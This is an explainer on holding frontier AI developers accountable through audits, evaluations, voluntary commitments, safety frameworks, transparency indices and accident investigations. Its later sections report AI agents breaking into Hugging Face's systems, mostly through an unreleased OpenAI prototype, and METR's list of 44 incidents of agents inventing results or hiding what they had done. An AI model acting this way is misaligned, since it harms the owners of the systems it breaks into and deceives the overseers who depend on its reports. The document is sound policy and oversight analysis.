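# Accountability for frontier AI developers: auditing, external scrutiny and regulation

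## What does it mean to hold an AI developer accountable?

Frontier AI is general-purpose artificial intelligence that is among the most capable at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build it. They sell it as chatbots and coding assistants, and charge other firms to build it into their own products. Most people affected by these products cannot see how a company made its model, what it found in testing or how well its safeguards work.

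An AI developer is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Independent audits, research by outsiders, reporting laws and lawsuits can all help to hold a developer accountable. They differ in who asks the questions, how much that person can see, and what happens when the answers are unsatisfactory.

### The stages of a model's life

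Every frontier AI product is built around a model, which is an enormous set of numbers called weights. The developer's computers adjust these weights during training until the model is good at producing text, code or images. Engineers call the whole product the system. It includes the model and the software around it, such as filters for dangerous requests and tools for searching the web. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, debug a program and answer a question about viruses, so nobody can list all its uses beforehand, let alone test them.

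*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading companies, counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. A model can therefore stop being frontier without changing, because newer models have overtaken it. Lawmakers prefer criteria that are easy to measure, so they use the computing power that went into training and the company's revenue. The developer is the company that trains the model. A bank that uses another company's model on its help page is a customer, and inspecting the bank would reveal little about why the model behaves as it does.

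The developer's decisions begin with whether to train a model, on which data, and with how much computing power. Outsiders can already help at this stage. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) suggests that they predict a model's abilities from smaller, similar models or from the training data, test the model regularly during training, and assess whether the company's precautions are still sufficient. Some developers publish a safety framework, which lists the severe risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold, and outsiders can hold them to it. Security also matters during training, because someone could steal the weights before the public knows the model exists.

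The developer's staff, and sometimes invited outsiders, then test the model by looking for dangerous abilities and trying to break the safeguards. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, went through six months of this testing. Anderljung and colleagues wanted at least six months of outside scrutiny for models of that generation, and more as the risks grew.

A company may use a model for its own work before releasing it. Checks that begin at release miss this internal deployment, which is easy to overlook because there is no launch and no customer to complain. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer might keep some dangerous systems in-house permanently, and that a model can cause harm without reaching an outside user.

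A company releases a model either by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting customers send requests over the internet, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. A company that keeps the weights can later restrict or withdraw the model, but it cannot control copies that people have downloaded.

After a model's release, engineers retrain it, change its filters and connect it to new tools, while users discover abilities that nobody found in testing. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A claim that independent experts have tested a model is of little use without a date and a version number.

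### What counts as accountability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) therefore defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum that receives the actor's account, such as a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens would not call it accountability if any of these elements were missing.

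Transparency, public consultation and government control do not by themselves make a developer accountable. A developer that publishes a long safety report has been transparent, and a forum may find the report useful, but publication alone does not oblige the company to answer to anyone. Inviting the public to comment on a plan does not count either, because consultation happens before the decision and does not require the company to justify it afterwards. A government that orders a company to switch off a model is exercising power over it, but the company gives an account only if the procedure makes it explain itself.

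Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thought that there must also be the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody ever uses it, and that without it a person is only handing over information. He chose the mild word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get wrongs put right. The forum need not act alone. Audit offices, for example, expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister. Outside testers of AI models are in much the same position, since they can report a fault but somebody else must have the power to act on it.

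Bovens wrote about public bodies, chiefly in the European Union, and his model fits private companies imperfectly. A minister owes parliament an account because parliament gave him his powers, but nobody delegated power to AI companies. Bovens allows for forums that never delegated power, such as courts, and for obligations that actors place on themselves, with voluntary audits as his example. But he also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward, rather than free to give whatever account it likes. A company that can cancel its audits when the results are embarrassing barely meets that requirement. Contracts and statutes make the obligation harder to drop.

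*Two Concepts of Accountability*, another paper by Bovens, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, the arrangement between actor and forum. A developer can be conscientious without answering to anyone, or careless despite facing a strict regulator. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether the mechanism exists, but they mostly have to take the virtue on trust.

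### One claim and its judges

Suppose a developer announces that its new model will not help an amateur make a biological weapon. That could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that its safeguards stop it from sharing the knowledge. To test the model's knowledge, testers need a version with the safeguards off, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model is able to answer. To test the safeguards, they need the version sold to customers and time to try to trick it. Somebody also has to decide what counts as help, since a model that only repeats a school textbook is no more useful to the amateur than the textbook.

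Few people can judge the results of tests for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Anderljung and colleagues note that this requires experience in countering such weapons and an understanding of what harm different pathogens do, and that perhaps only a few government bodies have both. The developer also cannot safely publish all its evidence, because a full list of the questions the model answered well would help anyone trying to build a weapon. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already withhold details of this kind. The public will therefore mostly get a conclusion, and must rely on someone who has seen the full evidence.

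Anybody may ask a developer for proof, but the power to insist on it varies. If the company refuses a journalist, the journalist can report the refusal. A large customer can make the evidence a condition of purchase. An evaluator whom the company has invited can run tests within agreed terms. A regulator can demand documents and levy fines if a statute gives it those powers, and a court can order the company to hand over records, though usually only after somebody has sued. Each applies a different standard, which Bovens called the problem of many eyes. A court may ask whether the company took reasonable care, while a biologist asks whether the amateur would have succeeded, and the company could pass one test and fail the other.

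If the claim turns out to be false, the response should depend largely on why. The testers may have missed something, an update or an inventive user may have made a once-true claim false, or the company may have known it was false. Anderljung and colleagues note that for about fifty years tobacco companies concealed data on the harm their products did, and they expect AI developers to face similar incentives. If the company made an honest mistake, it should fix the problem, perhaps taking the model off the market until the fix works. If it concealed the problem, it should also be penalized, since otherwise companies would benefit from hiding bad results. If the weapon has hurt people, they may seek compensation in court.

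None of this follows automatically. An invited evaluator who finds the claim false can only report it, and a confidentiality clause may limit even that. It is also hard to assign blame within a company where hundreds of people had some part in training the model, testing it and deciding to release it. Bovens called this the problem of many hands. Courts and regulators often avoid it by treating the organisation as a single actor, so they don't have to work out who did what.

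### Words that people confuse

People use several neighbouring terms as if they were interchangeable. The weapon claim helps to keep them apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test of what a model can do or tends to do, or of how well a safeguard works | Biologists try to get usable instructions out of the model |
| Audit | An independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion | Auditors ask whether the biologists' test was sound, whether they tested the model now on sale, and whether the company kept its own rules |
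| Certification | A formal statement that a product, organisation or person meets a standard | A recognised body attests that the safeguards meet a published standard |
| Licensing | Permission from an authority, without which an activity is unlawful | The company may not release the model until the authority agrees |
| Regulation | Rules that public authorities make and enforce | A law obliges the company to test for this danger and report the results |
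| Liability | A legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it | A court orders the company to compensate victims |

The most important distinction is between evaluation and audit. An evaluation produces a test score, which describes one version of a model under one set of conditions. Auditors can check whether that score is credible, but they need something to measure the company against. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) quotes an engineering standard that defines an audit as an independent evaluation of conformance to regulations, plans, specifications and the like. If a company claims only that it thought about safety before release, auditors can confirm the claim without the public learning anything useful. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to check companies against outside standards as well as their own claims.

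Anderljung and colleagues are wary of relying on criteria. They think outside examiners of frontier models may be better understood as scientists than as auditors, because the worst danger may not be on any checklist and because a company can tune its product to a known test, as Volkswagen did with emissions. That is a fair objection to an audit that consists only of a checklist, but criteria are still needed, because a scientist who finds something alarming needs a rule that obliges the company to respond.

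*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithm auditing or related work. It calls an audit first-party if the company's employees conduct it, second-party if the company hires contractors to conduct it, and third-party if it is conducted by outsiders who have no employment or contract with the company. Costanza-Chock described the drawback of each in an interview with the American radio programme Marketplace. Employees are well placed to find problems, but the public never hears what they found. Contractors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements. Independent outsiders can publish their findings but have the least access. Raji and colleagues had earlier made a similar point about outsiders, who could often only send a model requests and study its answers because companies guard training data and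 intermediate versions as trade secrets.

Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" more loosely. Their auditors would see a great deal of confidential material under an agreement with the developer, which might well pay them. Under the stricter usage, some of these auditors would count as contractors. A reader who sees the term on a developer's website therefore needs to know who chose the auditors, who paid them and who could have stopped them from publishing.

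### From outside audits to legal duties

The idea of holding AI developers accountable predates current models. In 2018 researchers tested commercial facial-analysis software from the outside and found far higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Such audits mostly came after a product was in use and had already caused harm. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, therefore proposed that companies audit their products internally during development. Each stage would produce documents that a later reviewer could follow, and an audit could lead the company to abandon the product. They borrowed from aviation and from medicine, where American law already requires makers of medical devices to keep their design process auditable. They wrote that the work would be "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", unlike the industry's usual way of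 working.

When a company's own employees audit it, the public still has to rely on the company's word. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) noted that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but few outsiders could check whether they were followed. They asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and for which people can produce evidence. They saw at least four ways to organise the checking: an independent body with state-backed power to punish, several government agencies, private expert organisations, or internal audits with some results made public. They also considered licensing auditors, but doubted that one licence could cover such a varied field. They thought private auditing should complement government regulation rather than replace it.

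Anderljung and colleagues applied the argument to large language models in 2023, after fifteen companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House that called for outside testing. They warned that poor scrutiny can be worse than none because it creates a false sense of security, and cited the energy company Enron, whose external auditors failed to report its fraud. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) found that the field still had only a handful of reputable auditing firms and no agreed method, and that it had become normal for companies to evaluate their own models. Even willing developers and testers were improvising. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested Anthropic's models, had shared little about its approach in order to stay impartial, and Anthropic later concluded that disclosing more information beforehand would have helped the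 testers find worrying behaviour.

In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage severe risks and lets government bodies verify their claims. The law has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Voluntary testing continues alongside these laws, typically under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

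## Why are AI's benefits not expected by default?

AI companies make large promises for their technology. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote of enormous advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development, global peace, and work and meaning, but he was describing a civilization that had already dealt with the risks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in September that advanced AI could speed up the development of medicines, strengthen infrastructure and help solve old scientific problems, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. He also warned that the abilities that make models more useful bring risks.

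So far the evidence of benefit is patchy. In December 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz discussed, in his weekly AI newsletter thezvi, an OpenAI mathematics paper that may contain new theory, which would be more impressive than solving an existing problem. A dispute over what the paper should have cited has cast doubt on whether the theory is new. He also described a study in which Anthropic followed 2,000 users of its chatbot Claude. Most were positive about AI's effects overall, and they were about as satisfied with life as the general public. But their sense of their own abilities declined slightly over six months, particularly among young adults, and there was no discernible link between how much they used Claude and their wellbeing. Claude's users are an unusual group, and an observational study cannot establish what caused the decline.

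Companies will build better coding assistants without a law requiring it, because customers will pay for them. The worry is that companies tend to neglect harms that aren't reflected in the price.

### What the price leaves out

If someone uses a chatbot to help make a weapon, the victims may be neither customers of the company that developed it nor the company itself. They never agreed to the risk, and they could not avoid it by buying from another company. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and pollution is the usual example. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that the risks of frontier AI fall largely on outsiders who can do little to contest them.

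Customers can avoid a bad product only if they can tell it is bad. A buyer soon notices when a model writes poor code, but may never learn that thieves could easily steal its weights. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Customers who cannot tell a well-guarded model from a badly guarded one will not pay extra for better security, which puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Without this information, organisations also hesitate to use AI where mistakes have serious consequences, so the public misses some of its benefits.

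Developers also compete on speed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares them to two prisoners who each do better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. A company might want the whole industry to slow down but not dare to do so alone. Leo Gao, who works on OpenAI's technical staff, said, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." There is also strong financial pressure against slowing down. Axios estimated that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depended on the AI story. American companies and officials also fear that China will take the lead if they slow down alone.

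Finally, a company cannot pay out more than it has. An accident large enough to bankrupt a developer costs its shareholders as much as one ten times worse. They therefore have little financial reason to spend money on preventing the largest disasters, which worry the public most.

### A safeguard that nobody buys

Suppose a developer can add a safeguard for $100 million. The safeguard cuts by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would cost other people $50 billion. It is therefore worth $500 million to society (1% of $50 billion), for a net gain of $400 million.

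If the developer expects to bear a tenth of the loss through lawsuits and lost business, the safeguard saves it only $50 million and costs it $100 million. Even a careful, well-informed developer could therefore decline. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer bore at least a fifth of the loss.

Suppose the safeguard also delays the product by a month, during which the developer loses $200 million in profit to a competitor that did not wait. The safeguard then costs the developer $300 million in total, so the developer would have to bear 60 per cent of the loss to break even. The cost to society hardly changes, because the competitor gains most of what the developer loses.

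Stricter courts might not be enough to fix this. Suppose two developers would each bear 30 per cent of the loss from an accident with their own model. The safeguard saves each of them $150 million, so each has a net gain of $50 million if both install it. But either can take $200 million from the other by skipping it.

| | B installs the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A installs the safeguard | A gains $50 million, B gains $50 million | A loses $150 million, B gains $200 million |
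| A skips it | A gains $200 million, B loses $150 million | Neither gains or loses |

Whatever B does, A earns more by skipping the safeguard, and B faces the same choice. So both skip it, although each would be $50 million better off if both installed it. A rule that binds both companies would solve the problem. An agreement between them might also solve it, if each could check whether the other was keeping it.

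The developer's wealth also matters. Suppose the law made it pay for all the harm, but it had only $10 billion to lose. A one per cent chance of losing that is an expected loss of $100 million, exactly what the safeguard costs. A company with less money would decline to buy the safeguard, even under the strictest liability law.

These figures are invented, and in practice the hardest one to find is the one-percentage-point cut in risk. If the safeguard cut the risk by only a tenth of a point, it would be worth $50 million to society, and a law requiring it would cause a net loss of $50 million. Whoever writes the rules therefore needs good evidence of how well safeguards work, and the companies hold most of that evidence.

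### What already restrains developers

The example does not establish the developer's share of the loss, and critics of the market-failure argument can reply that it is larger than a tenth. A company that causes a disaster may also lose its reputation, its customers and its best engineers. Amodei thinks a company can use such pressures to improve its rivals' practices. In the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November 2026, he recalled asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He wrote that those companies then became much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media had sometimes had the same effect.

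Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but noted that job candidates have a reason to give the answer Anthropic hopes for. He also objected that Anthropic has to stay near the frontier to set this example, which encourages everyone else to speed up. Amodei runs Anthropic and his account makes the company look good, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

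Large customers can insist on evidence, and insurers can charge a careless company more, but their first concern is their own losses. A bank will want to know whether a model leaks account details, but has less reason to ask whether it could help someone on another continent make a pathogen. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to rule on insurers' requests to exclude these risks from their policies.

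Liability law lets strangers sue for harm, and it already applies to AI companies. Under Amodei's proposal for federal legislation, companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed all the new safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. But victims have to discover what went wrong and prove that it injured them, and by then the harm has happened.

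Companies do sometimes accept a disadvantage to take precautions that no law requires. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. A company in the simple example would not have done that. However, Anthropic plans to try waiting only 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on future models, while Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. A company would behave this way if waiting put it at less of a disadvantage when its rivals had to wait too, though a short trial may also be a sensible place to start.

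The most serious objection is that governments fail too. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, does not want officials to write safety standards for frontier models yet. He wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that "the odds are high that any such effort would worsen safety and security practices". An essay in Lawfare, an American legal publication, raises the related problem that many bills treat AI as a fixed technology, so their definitions may not fit future models. Joseph Miller, who founded the campaign group PauseAI UK, worries more about what happens if governments stay out. He told CBS News that developers "probably aren't going to do it without the government stepping in".

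Ball and Miller disagree about who should write the rules, but Ball does want somebody to check the companies. He compares the present laws in California and New York to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts without ever having them audited. A market sceptic and a government sceptic can both accept independent checks, because checking whether a company kept its own promises does not require officials to know the best way to build a safe model, though such checks are useful only if the promises are worth checking.

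Amodei has moved in the same direction. Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, arguing that the risks were not yet clear enough for precise rules. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he decided in June 2026 that transparency was no longer enough, after an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview had upset assumptions about computer security. He called for compulsory testing by outsiders, modelled on aircraft inspection.

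### How voluntary promises have fared

If reputation and goodwill were enough, companies should have kept the promises they made in public. Two groups of researchers have scored them.

The White House commitments of 2023 had eight parts, which covered security, research on social risks and outside testing. Apple joined the original fifteen signatories in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about three-quarters of the answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

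The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The average for this commitment is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract and 22.9 per cent in its main text, but only the lower figure is consistent with eleven zeros. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

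A zero in this study does not prove that a company broke a commitment, because most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. A company may also have good reasons to keep its security details private. Some high scores mean little, because companies that make no audio or images automatically passed the questions about labelling them. The study also cannot show whether companies did these things because of the commitments or would have done them anyway. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so even a company that kept all of them had no official way to show it.

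Sixteen companies made the next round of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where they agreed to publish safety frameworks. Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* reports that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that ten of the original sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the agreement by February 2025. The group's highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic.

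Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the twelve frameworks that companies had published. Six signatories, including the French company Mistral, had published none. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18.

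These scores look very low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard from much older industries. A better comparison is with what the companies have shown to be possible. A framework that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The study measures only what companies wrote down, so it may underrate careful companies with short documents and overrate careless companies with long ones. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

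Stelling and colleagues give an example of how little a written promise may bind a company. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework with specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI also released Grok 4 without the report on its test results that it had committed to share. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies' frameworks may do more to help the companies improve their own practice than to help outsiders hold them to account.

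### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, listed levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. This was one of the firmest promises in the industry, but Anthropic dropped it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

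Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will wait until it can too.

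In an announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but found that more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. Governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic described the political climate as hostile to regulation. The strongest safeguards might also be beyond any one company. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called protection of model weights against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

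The main justification given in the policy was competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive also told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

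This argument, also given in the table above, is reasonable. But Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would make a serious sacrifice to keep it. A later revision, published in April (Anthropic, 2026), made clear that the company can still pause whenever it thinks that is right. It always could, and outsiders had valued the promise because it took away some of that discretion. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and he asks why any other company should now make one.

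Anthropic says that its old policy pushed staff to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. The policy's principles also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it admitted the problem instead. It now publishes goals that it grades itself on and a risk report every three to six months. It requires outside review only when a report both covers a model it judges highly capable and leaves out a significant amount of information.

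The voluntary system produced real safeguards where one company could manage them, but failed where safety might have meant falling behind rivals. Amodei welcomes efforts such as the White House accord of 2026, but he now says that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

### Six tests for accountability

Independent checks and legal duties are meant to hold developers accountable better than promises do, but they can also fail. An accountability system must do six things, and no single mechanism is likely to do all six, because a thorough investigation takes time and a lawsuit begins only after someone has been harmed.

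- Detect problems before they cause harm. Someone has to look while the developer can still change or withhold the model, including when only its own staff are using it.
- Convince sceptics. People who distrust the company need a reason to believe the result. Wang and colleagues could not tell a missing safeguard from a missing web page, and a press release would not have helped them.
- Change decisions. A bad finding must be able to delay a release or force a repair, even when a rival is about to launch. Otherwise the developer in the example will read the report and still decline to buy the safeguard.
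- Repair harm. Victims need to find out what caused their injury, and there has to be enough money to compensate them, from the company, an insurer or somebody else.
- Keep up with the technology. Anthropic's laboratory trial fell behind the models it was meant to inform, and laws can fall further behind. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.
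- Cost less than it saves. Ball's rough estimate is that financial audits cost American public companies less than 0.1 per cent of their revenue on average. At that rate, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay up to $50 million. If the audit led it to install the safeguard in the example, society would still be $350 million better off, before counting the cost of any delay to useful systems.

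## How do outsiders learn what happens inside a developer?

Most of what the public knows about a frontier developer comes from the developer. The company decides what to publish about its models, and it is often the first to find out when one of them has caused trouble. Reporting rules can require it to share some of what it knows, and employees sometimes disclose what the company would rather keep secret. All of this depends on someone inside the company noticing a problem and passing it on.

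### What the documents contain

A safety framework sets out what a company will do when a model crosses a threshold for dangerous abilities, and ideally lets outsiders predict how the company would respond to a given test result. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that outsiders often cannot make such predictions. Even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. For example, it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI's leaders can override the group that advises them on safety. xAI has thresholds but no procedure linking them to release decisions.

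A system card accompanies a model's release and describes what the company tested, what it found and what safeguards it added. A low score on a test of hacking ability is reassuring only if the testers gave the model good tools, plenty of time and repeated attempts, so readers need to know whether they did. Specialists call this elicitation, and the index checks whether companies explain how they did it. It also checks whether companies ran trials to measure how much more harm people could do with the model's help.

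A model that its developer never releases may never get a system card. In July 2026, AI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models and datasets. An internal prototype that OpenAI had never planned to launch carried out most of the intrusion.

Risk reports, such as Anthropic's, can fill this gap because they assess the danger from a company's models as a whole, including those in internal use. METR published a similar report in May 2026 on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs and searching the web. The four companies gave METR non-public information and access to their most capable internal models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR listed 44 incidents in which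 agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by inventing results or hiding what they had done. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) includes system cards, private reports from companies and METR's own tests among the sources for the list. Someone who read only the companies' public documents would have missed some of these incidents.

### Grading the companies

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June from company documents, news reports, outside tests and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0,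 and then averaged the six area scores.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | D |
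| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The top three companies did best on sharing information and worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The institute admits that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that official reports are true. Like Wang and colleagues, who scored companies on their White House commitments, it struggles to tell a company with poor safeguards from one that says little about them. It does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

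The letter grades also make some differences look larger or smaller than they are. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between editions, but it missed a C+ by 0.02 points. Google DeepMind also got a C, with a much lower score. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell how far they disagreed.

Some indicators measure agreement with a cause, such as whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company could oppose such a ban and still be careful. Another indicator rewards companies for answering the institute's own survey. These are only two of the 37 indicators, so they probably do not explain why Mistral came last. The framework grades do not independently confirm the low scores from Stelling and colleagues, because their organisation, SaferAI, supplied the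 criteria and much of the evidence for both.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower, since it measures only what companies disclose. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reported an average score of 40 out of 100, a significant fall from the year before. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's fuller article of the same title, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, says the two companies disclosed nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or what they did to reduce those risks.

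The fall in the average may exaggerate how much companies changed, because the researchers had made several indicators harder to satisfy and had added four companies, including both that scored 14. They also collected information in different ways. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports about their own models, while the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's. A company that takes part may be able to supply facts the researchers could not have found.

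*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also discloses a possible conflict of interest, which is that Klyman started a job at Google in October 2025. The scores were final by then, and a colleague reviewed his work.

Both indices are more useful for finding gaps than for ranking companies. A customer or regulator can ask a company about any indicator on which it scored zero.

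### What publication cannot do

Forcing companies to publish everything would create new dangers. Thieves could use a full account of how a company guards its weights, and hackers could use a list of unfixed software flaws. When OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software, it told that company privately so that the company could fix it.

Other material would be safe to publish but almost impossible for most people to use. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI handed over about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. This used roughly $400,000 worth of free access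 to AI models, so a journalist with the same files and an ordinary budget could have analysed little of the material.

Companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons, which outsiders cannot easily distinguish from safety reasons. An outside reader who has seen everything can give the public some assurance without revealing the secrets. OpenAI let METR quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. METR's investigators had seen the originals, and METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

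None of this helps with problems that the company has not noticed or understood. After an accident, somebody has to look for them.

### Learning from accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigates American airline crashes, and the airlines have no say in who investigates. They must preserve the wreckage and their records, and the board can compel evidence, question employees and hire outside experts. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a similar agency for AI, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. It would open an investigation only after clearly defined events and would protect certain confidential information. One agency would take the lead so that a developer would not face several investigations of the same incident.

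Such a system begins with prompt notice, so that a company that has been broken into can change its passwords and check what the intruder took. Independent investigators then work out what happened, so that the company under suspicion does not choose the questions. Finally, they publish the lessons so that other companies can look for the same fault. AI developers may well have faults in common. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

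The comparison with aviation has limits. A plane crash is hard to miss, whereas an AI agent can enter a computer system without the system's owner noticing. Investigators may also need to experiment with the model, because the records alone may not explain its behaviour. METR therefore wants them to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for signs that the company had rewarded similar behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

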